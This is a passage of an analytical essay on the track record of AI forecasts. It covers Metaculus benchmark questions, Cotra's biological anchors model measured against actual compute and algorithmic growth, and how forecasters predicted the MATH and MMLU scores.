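Forecasters allow for growth over longer periods and can overestimate it. On the 21 benchmark questions that resolved within about a year, the average outcome was at the 71st percentile of the forecast, so the forecasts were too low on average. On the 11 that resolved after about two years, it was at the 47th, so they were no longer too low. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 on all three dates in the tournament, probably because researchers had moved on to harder tests, while the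 median forecasts rose from 90.7 to 91.9.

The period matters too, since nearly all these questions resolved before or just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a later set of forecasts, whose medians were mostly close to the actual results on benchmarks related to AI research.

### What 69 questions can show

The tournament's organisers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, so uneventful outcomes count as much as surprising ones. A list of AI milestones would leave out the SQuAD record of 2023, for example, because nothing happened. Including such outcomes lets us check whether the forecasters' stated uncertainty was right. Of the 69 outcomes, 31 fell in the middle half of the forecast, close to the 34 or 35 expected, but 14 fell below the 10th percentile, twice the expected number. We can't check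 this with a single yes-or-no question, such as Metaculus' later ones on gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad or on the Riemann hypothesis. If a crowd gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the crowd may have been wrong, or the event may simply have been unlikely.

The 69 questions provide less evidence than 69 independent questions would. Many are about the same measure on different dates, and the full set covers only about 30 measures. The 2022 stock market slump spoiled the forecasts for both Alphabet and a fund of technology shares, and a single chip shortage spoiled both graphics card forecasts. Many of the same people also answered different questions, because anyone who wanted a prize had to answer a whole round. One person's mistaken view could therefore affect dozens of forecasts.

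None of these studies compared the crowd with a no-change forecast, which is much harder to beat than a flat curve when a record doesn't change for two years. Prieto had no clear answer for 42 of the 111 questions, including those with the longest horizons, so they are missing from the analysis. A question author told Dillon of plans to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions within weeks, but 18 months later that had not happened.

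## Biological anchors, 2020: a compute-based model checked against its inputs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a compute-based model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The model's median date was about 2050, and its forecasts extended to 2100, whereas the Metaculus questions that Prieto graded resolved within two years.

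We can't check that date yet. Under the model, transformative AI had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so its absence as of December 2026 is very little evidence either way. The inputs are easier to judge, because the model depends on how fast a few quantities grow each year and we now have more than five years of data on them.

### How the model works

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the model step by step. Cotra split the forecast into how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and in what year a developer could afford that much.

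Cotra's model measures computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing a human brain. She considered six answers, the "biological anchors".

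| Anchor | What training is compared to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network as powerful as the brain | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | the same, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a network as powerful as the brain | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
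| Neural network, long horizon | a network as powerful as the brain | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count operations directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The lifetime count came to only about 10^27 operations, and she raised it partly because human-built machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

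Each of the other four anchors is the product of the operations a model needs to process one second's worth of human experience and the seconds of experience it needs for training. The second number depends on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better. That might be one sentence for a true-or-false question, but it could be much longer for a skill whose results take months to appear. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium horizon from there to 12 days, and her long horizon from there to 32 years. She called the effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

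To answer the second question, she projected three trends from 2025:

- The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

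Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so the largest run that year would use 4 × 10^26. After that, the compute developers can afford rises while the compute required falls, and each anchor has a year in which the two meet. Cotra weighted the anchors to combine these years into a probability curve, with about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

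### The inputs against the record

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in a successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective from February 2026, applied his comparison to Cotra's own model. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold in the model. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase, compared with a forecast of 600-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the forecast increase was 0.54 of the actual one.

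The 3.6 seems to describe the years up to 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise quickly. Her trends from 2025 onwards multiply together to only 2.3 to 2.6 a year. The next table shows both periods, along with superforecasters' forecasts from a 2022 tournament described later in this section. Entries are yearly multiples, so 1.3 means 30% growth.

| Input | Cotra, to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Superforecasters, from 2024 | Measured |
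|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | about 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.09 | about 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.35–1.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 2.3–2.6 | 2.0 | 10.7 |

Cotra's spending forecast was good. She predicted a $1 billion training run, an extravagant figure in 2020, and was only about a year early. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. At the measured growth rate, spending would reach $1 billion one year later. Cotra had become less confident in the figure by August 2022, after a slump in technology shares.

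She was also close on prices. Some of the remaining gap arose because developers lengthened training runs, which she had left out. But algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total miss, measured in orders of magnitude. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest in 2012. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The six results fit a curve in which the computation required halves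 every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

The study gave a rate more than twice as high as the one Cotra used. She lowered it because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. This adjustment caused roughly a third of her error on algorithms, and the rest came from the study's own estimate.

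Both reasons were sensible, but task difficulty turned out to matter more. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with less compute. Later research showed that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and developers of frontier models work on the hard ones.

The only other systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's from 2013, which covered six fields and mostly predated deep learning. Progress in those fields was similar or slightly slower, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

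The measured 200% is itself an estimate, because researchers can't observe the quality of an algorithm directly. They compare models trained with different amounts of compute and attribute to algorithms the improvement that compute doesn't explain. This estimate is too low if the developers with the best algorithms also train the biggest models, because the method then credits compute with some of the gain, and too high if the best algorithms come from developers with little compute. Estimates also vary with what is measured. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* and the discussion under it estimate how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, with results from about 16-fold a year upwards. Cotra's model needs the rate at the frontier, which may be much lower. Still, all of these estimates are far above 30%.

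### What the 2022 tournament expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, which ran from June to October 2022, included questions about some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted the answers into a form the model could use. The questions were not identical to Cotra's, and only about 30 of the 80 superforecasters answered each one.

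Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI put the largest run at $60 million in 2023, so spending passed the forecast more than a year early. It may have passed it before they even made the forecast, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but OpenAI didn't announce it until March 2023. Cotra had allowed for such delays in 2020 by guessing that the largest unreleased model was two to eight times as big as the largest published one. The tournament's question also covered unreleased models, but its participants didn't mention them.

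Hadshar reports that the superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Actual spending has been growing by about 150% a year. The experts came from several fields, because too few AI specialists answered for a separate analysis.

The long-run growth rates can't be scored until 2050. Growth of 150% a year can't last until then, since it would take the cost of the largest run from $60 million in 2023 to more than annual US economic output before 2040. But the superforecasters expected the slowdown to have started already. Their medians imply that the largest run in 2050 will cost about $300 million. GPT-4.5's training run passed that figure a little over two years after the tournament closed, which gives a waiting-time ratio of about 12.

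Many participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for a few years. Another thought language models were running out of training text, and that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a DeepMind model from earlier that year. GPT-4 used dozens of times as much computation as Chinchilla. The higher forecasts came from people who, like Cotra, based their estimates on what the big technology companies could afford.

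The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, forecasting a halving time of 1.6 years. The question used the same image-classification measure as Hernandez and Brown. Participants who extended its historical trend predicted faster progress than the median participant, who assumed that the trend would slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, and finds that individual participants did not beat either a no-change forecast or simple trend extrapolation. On spending, which was rising exponentially, trend extrapolation would have been far more accurate than a no-change forecast.

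Most of the superforecasters also didn't believe in the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, they gave 3.75%, though this was for a stricter definition (world economic output growing more than 15% in a year). Their answers were not very consistent, since they gave a lower chance, 3%, of growth that fast by 2100.

### Recomputing the date

If transformative AI needs 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms, it needs twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Training compute that grows 3.6-fold a year gains log10(3.6), or 0.556, orders of magnitude a year. Starting in 2020, it would take 21.6 years to gain twelve, reaching the requirement around 2042. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it would take 11.7 years, until about 2032.

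The first date is earlier than Cotra's because her growth rate drops after 2025. Five years of 3.6-fold annual growth followed by 2.4-fold annual growth gives 2049, almost exactly her headline date. Replacing only the first five years with the measured 10.7-fold growth, and keeping her slower rate afterwards, gives 2043. The growth that had occurred by 2025 therefore moves the forecast about six years earlier, and the other eleven years of the shift to 2032 depend on growth continuing at 10.7-fold a year.

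Other people have rerun the model, or built successors to it, with different inputs.

| Version | What changed | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | – | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | her own revisions | 2040 |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | spending, prices, algorithms | about 2090 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI speeds up AI research | 2043 |
| Direct Approach model, 2023 | scaling laws instead of anchors, newer growth rates | 2036 |
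| Direct Approach model, superforecasters' inputs | spending, algorithms | 2065 |
| Crox, 2025 | Davidson's model with measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Crox, 2025 | the same, with a lower compute requirement (mean of three scenarios) | about 2030 |

These versions don't all forecast quite the same event. Davidson and Crox, for example, estimate when AI could do every job in the economy.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI that does part of the research speeds up its own improvement. In his model, AI that can perform all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of them, but the feedback loop shortens the median time between the two to only three years.

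Crox's 2030 is the most quoted of the corrected dates. Astral Codex Ten attributes it to Epoch AI's growth figures, but by Crox's own breakdown those figures only moved the date from 2040, the result from the version of Davidson's model he used, to late 2034. He also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, which he calculated by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and working forward from there. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. He then worked out three scenarios, and 2030 is their mean. The aggressive scenario gives 2026 and the conservative one 2035. The central one still gives 2027 or 2028, although it slows the growth of compute from 2025 onwards because he doubted that developers would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for a data centre.

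The growth rates in that calculation were measured, but the 2.5% is a guess that affects the result about as much as they do. Crox allowed for anything from 1% to 10%.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws instead of brain comparisons to bound the computation required. Epoch AI says the model's output illustrates what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and isn't the staff's considered view.

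### The objections and how they have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole method was flawed. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some change in how people build AI that nobody could express as a multiplier on compute. He also argued that timelines should be shorter than Cotra's, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

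Most specialists now expect dates well before 2050, so he looks right about the direction, but the new paradigm has not appeared. Astral Codex Ten counts one break in trend since Cotra's report, in 2024, when developers started training models to use more computation to work out an answer. That change left the basic method in place, and the scaling laws have mostly held.

The dispute about the anchors is harder to settle. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly did not make. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky on method, arguing that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, threw out the anchors and used his own estimate.

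So far, only the lowest anchor can be tested. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the largest runs reached the lifetime anchor's 10^28 effective operations in about 2025, and transformative AI did not follow. That is evidence against an anchor that had 5% of the weight. The largest runs would reach the next anchor, 10^32, around 2029 if growth continued. Cotra's requirement may well be much too high, as Crox's figure implies, but the people who say so are relying on their impression of how close today's systems are to transformative AI, not on a measurement.

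The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. With enough cheap computation, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable, so the conclusion is built in. This argument has held up poorly as stated, because spending and algorithms have grown faster than chips have improved, and on current forecasts the crossing would come before Moore's law has time to matter much. But Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". This turned out to be the most useful criticism of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the related point that Cotra had spent most of her effort on the compute requirement, a distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude, and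 relatively little on the trends.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and thought algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers instead of distributions for quantities such as the price halving time. He was right on both counts. If yearly growth could be anything from 2.4-fold to 10.7-fold, the twelve orders of magnitude would take anywhere from 12 to 32 years. With growth fixed, nearly all the spread in Cotra's forecast came from the anchors, and a date around 2030 had a probability of 8%. Cotra did warn readers about the weak inputs and gave them a spreadsheet to change the numbers, but readers couldn't tell from the probabilities alone which input to change.

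### Compute over short ranges

Cotra had to extrapolate compute across about twelve orders of magnitude. Over two to four, the method has a much better record.

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI fitted a power law to the loss of smaller models trained the same way, each with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A similar fit predicted how many short programming problems in a set GPT-4 would solve. OpenAI published these forecasts together with the results, so outsiders could not have checked them in advance.

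The same report describes a test of whether a model judges a bet by its expected value or by how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

David Owen of Epoch AI ran a broader check in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using eleven families of language models. He fitted curves of benchmark score against training compute and tested them on models trained with about ten times more compute than those in the fit. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score and 18 points for individual tasks. Scores on individual tasks often stay flat for a long time and then jump, and averaging smooths out these jumps.

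Training compute has recently grown fourfold to sixfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 15 to 20 months, and the backtest is evidence about forecasts made a year or two ahead. Owen also did it in hindsight, knowing how much compute each model had used. A forecaster would have had to predict that too, and the tournament's spending forecasts failed because of an error of that kind. Extrapolating across many more orders of magnitude from a few small models can go badly wrong, as it did in the next case, where researchers used parameter counts to estimate how large a model would need to be for the MATH benchmark.

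Both tests cover a period when training compute largely determined how good a model was. Since 2024, the same model can score much higher if it uses more compute on each answer. A curve fitted to training compute alone therefore leaves out part of the cause, and forecasters now have to project both training compute and compute per answer.

Later work also casts doubt on multiplying compute and algorithms as if they were independent. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small experiments. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, one of them reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If that holds, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and models that slow only the growth of spending after 2030 would still give dates that are too early.

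## MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2025: two benchmarks that saturated early

In August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. By the end of 2024 the record was 94.8%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school, university and professional knowledge, rose from about 50% to 86.4% in less than two years. Forecasters made predictions of the top scores on both benchmarks in 2021 and again in 2022. The paper that introduced MATH had also extrapolated MATH scores from model size, and its error was far larger than any forecaster's.

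### The two benchmarks

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from US high school contests, with 5,000 set aside for testing. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles someone can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is 7, because there is one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The AI system must write the final answer, and a program checks it against the key, so guessing is nearly useless. Six university students each had an hour to try 20 of the problems by hand. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

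*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. One of the easiest is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, …, 100 (there are 76). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Paid online workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. The paper estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, partly from educated guesses.

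Unlike MATH, MMLU had no clear starting score in August 2021. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when given a few example questions, the smaller UnifiedQA scored 48.9%, and the leaderboard listed 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training.

### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the MATH and MMLU papers, had his research group commission forecasts through Hypermind, which had run Open Philanthropy's AI questions in parallel with Metaculus. Forecasters entered a probability distribution for the record score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each yearly question.

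The contest also covered Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can recognise actions in short videos, and Adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how often an image classifier is still right after an attacker slightly alters the pixels to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
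| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH.

The share of the actual gain that was forecast for MATH is (12.7 − 6.9)/(50.3 − 6.9), or 0.13. For MMLU it is 0.56 if the starting score is 43.9%, 0.44 if it is 48.9% and 0.24 if it is 53.9%. The forecast gains were all in the right direction but much too small.

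Steinhardt found the adversarial CIFAR-10 result somewhat worrying, because robustness is a safety property and this was the only benchmark to fall short of the forecast. But the result was less than four points below the forecast, within the range forecasters had considered possible. One result in one year can't show that safety research lags behind the rest of the field.

The MATH score also depended on the timing of one release. Google published its Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The waiting-time ratio is less sensitive to the exact release date. The forecasters' medians for later years were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so they expected the record to reach Minerva's 50.3% in about May or June 2025, 3.8 years after August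 2021. The actual wait was under 11 months, which gives a ratio of about 4.

The MMLU forecasts failed earlier. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, above the forecast for June 2022. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported 67.6% for Chinchilla and noted that this beat even the June 2023 forecast of 63.4%. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion).

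The forecasts from 2021 were closer for the later years, at least for MATH.

| Date of record | Forecast made in 2021 | Result | Share of gain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.13 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 0.22 |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | 0.51 or less |

The last result comes from a Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Its final crowd forecast was 95%, but forecasting stayed open until the day it resolved, so that forecast shouldn't count as a successful prediction. The share improved partly because scores can't exceed 100%. Once the record passed 90%, it had very little room left to rise, while the forecast kept rising.

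### Was the contest badly run?

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the record score will be about 10% and a 20% chance that somebody will find a better method and reach 40%. That distribution has a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the interface allows a standard deviation of at most 5 points, a bell curve centred on 16% gives a score of 40% almost no probability, so the recorded forecast leaves out the jump the forecaster thought was possible.

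Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety who took part, thought the limit on curve width mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. He gave a 40% chance that wider curves would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH he had not used the full width allowed. He would have put more weight on high scores if he could have added a second peak to his curve, but he was about 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

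A second forecast supports him. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record for 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. The group gave roughly a 25% chance that the 2026 record would exceed 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. Neither the interface nor low pay explains this miss, and Samotsvety generally expected more from AI than other forecasters did.

A participant in both this contest and the later tournament, commenting under one of Steinhardt's posts, thought that Hypermind's traders were less well informed and suspected that the site's plot of current scores had pulled uninformed forecasters' estimates down. That is plausible, but Steinhardt, who had helped build MATH, had expected slower progress on it than Hypermind's crowd did.

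The history of earlier language benchmarks would have been a useful guide for the crowd. The MMLU paper reports that systems matched or beat humans within a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and in about the same time on its harder successor. On LAMBADA, where a system has to predict the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. Lifland later listed neglecting this base rate among his mistakes. In 2021, though, there was a reasonable argument, based on a measured trend, that MATH was different.

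### Extrapolating MATH from model size

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on MATH and got scores of 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%. They wrote that if accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of model size, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%.

The smallest and largest scores are enough to reproduce the figure. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters added 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. Going from 6.9% to 40% would take another 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold increases, and 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 is roughly 10^35. A least-squares line through all four scores gives more than ten times as many parameters. Both estimates extrapolate about 26 or more orders of magnitude from data that cover little more than one.

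Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, about 23 orders of magnitude fewer than the extrapolated trend line required for 40%. The paper's conclusion was more accurate than its extrapolation. The paper said that making models bigger would be impractical and that progress needed better algorithms, which is roughly what happened, and it did not rule out reaching 40%. Better algorithms arrived within 16 months, but readers could not have estimated that timing from the extrapolation.

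*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists the changes that made Minerva so much better. One was to have the model write out its reasoning before the answer. The MATH paper had tried this on the largest GPT-2 model, and accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because one early mistake made the rest of the reasoning go wrong. The paper said the technique should help once models made fewer mistakes. Google built Minerva on PaLM, which was 360 times as large as that GPT-2 and gained about 40 points on a set of easier word problems by reasoning step by step.

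Google also trained Minerva further on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas, which earlier data collection had often filtered out. This too had a precedent in the MATH paper, where a model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on practice problems matched one with 13 billion that had not.

The biggest measured gain, almost 17 points, came from having Minerva write many solutions to each problem and submit the most common final answer. If 30% of the solutions reach the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right answer wins the vote even though most of the solutions are wrong. The 62-billion-parameter version was right about 28% of the time with a single attempt and about 43% with voting, and at least 68% of problems had a correct solution among 256 attempts.

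Size also mattered more with these methods. The largest Minerva scored 7 points higher than the version with 62 billion parameters, or about 7.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, six times the slope for GPT-2. So the 2021 trend was accurate for a method that barely worked, but useless for predicting scores under the next method. By contrast, OpenAI kept the training method fixed when it forecast GPT-4's loss, and the trend held over three orders of magnitude.

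### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 30 June 2023, after an hour-long exercise with his research group. He was also responsible for settling any ambiguous results, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

He began by extrapolating the rise in MATH scores from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he rounded to 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would give 85.1%. (He counted the interval as 15 months, but it was nearly 16, which gives 83%.) He noted that new benchmarks usually have one huge jump followed by slower gains, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast and got 71%.

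He then estimated that better voting might add 8 points, more training on technical text about 5, a better-trained base model 4, and better step-by-step prompting 3 to 5. Since some of these might not happen and others might exceed his guess, he settled on a median gain of 21 points, which also leads to 71%. He gave a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, based partly on how rarely labs had published record-breaking language models. He then moved his median to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

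For MMLU he relied more on the trend. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva scored 20 points higher on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the test. Combining the two models' strengths would give 74.2%, so he extrapolated from that figure.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH (result 69.6%) | Share of gain | MMLU (result 86.4%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
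| No change | 50.3% | 0 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Straight trend line | 85.1% | 1.80 | 89% | 1.14 |
| Trend line, slowed by judgement | 71% | 1.07 | 85% | 0.93 |
| Steinhardt's final median | 73% | 1.18 | 82% | 0.77 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 0.72 | 72.5% | 0.26 |

The trend line, slowed to 60% of its old speed for MATH and 75% for MMLU, missed by only 1.4 points on each benchmark. Steinhardt chose these slowdowns before he knew the results, so this was a forecast and not a fit to known data, but two results are too few to tell whether the method would work again.

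Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The MATH result was within the Hypermind crowd's range, but the MMLU result was far outside its MMLU range for the second year running. The crowd's July median for MMLU was below the 74.2% implied by two existing models, as Steinhardt pointed out at the time. Google's Flan-PaLM passed that median in October 2022, scoring 75.2%.

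*Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, set the MATH record with a version of GPT-4 that had extra training on mathematical text. Steinhardt had anticipated most of the sources of improvement, but he had overlooked that bigger models usually get more training data too, and that a new record holder can lack an advantage the old one had. OpenAI's extra training used 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

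The result also depended on which methods counted. The OpenAI paper described a better way of choosing among sampled answers, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified it because its training had used forbidden data. Counting it would have put the record near 80% and made his median forecast too low instead of too high. In August 2023, after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. One of the benchmark's makers argued that this should not count, since a program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible number.

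Sarma and colleagues write that in the second year machine learning researchers improved while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for this is weak. It is mostly Steinhardt's two forecasts and his comparison of the two groups in a tournament that asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. He graded the groups against the Metaculus crowd's later forecast for 2024 because nobody yet knew the outcome. Researchers also recorded no forecasts in 2021 from which to measure an improvement. Steinhardt's claim that they would have done worse than Hypermind rested on his own expectations and on conversations with colleagues.

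### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament whose forecasts of training costs appeared in the previous section had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on the risks it covered, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everybody could revise their forecasts after another round of debate. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

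The Forecasting Research Institute later reported the probability each group had given to the scores AI systems went on to achieve. The third benchmark, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 12.2% | 30.0% |

On each of the three benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcome two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the benchmarks were independent, the experts would have given the combined outcome about 17 times as much probability. But the same few language models set the scores on all three, so this is closer to one success than three. Both groups were surprised by these results, and more surprised by the olympiad result in the next section.

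Some of the superforecasters' error came from not following the news. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt thought they had missed the Minerva result, which came out shortly before the first forecasts were due, and that some of the experts may have seen it in time. By the last stage, at least one participant cited Minerva's jump as a warning not to underestimate progress. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, while the record reached 94.8% by the end of that year. The Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecasts of 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025 were also too low.

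One participant declined to forecast MMLU because they had seen GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Similarly, DeepMind's staff knew about the Fan Hui match while outsiders were still betting on it.

Sempere suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation, as startups adapted to low interest rates. The tournament results give this mixed support. Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology in their own fields as much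 as any insight into language models.

### People against simple rules

Across the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat the simple rules, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule and no sign of beating the trend line.

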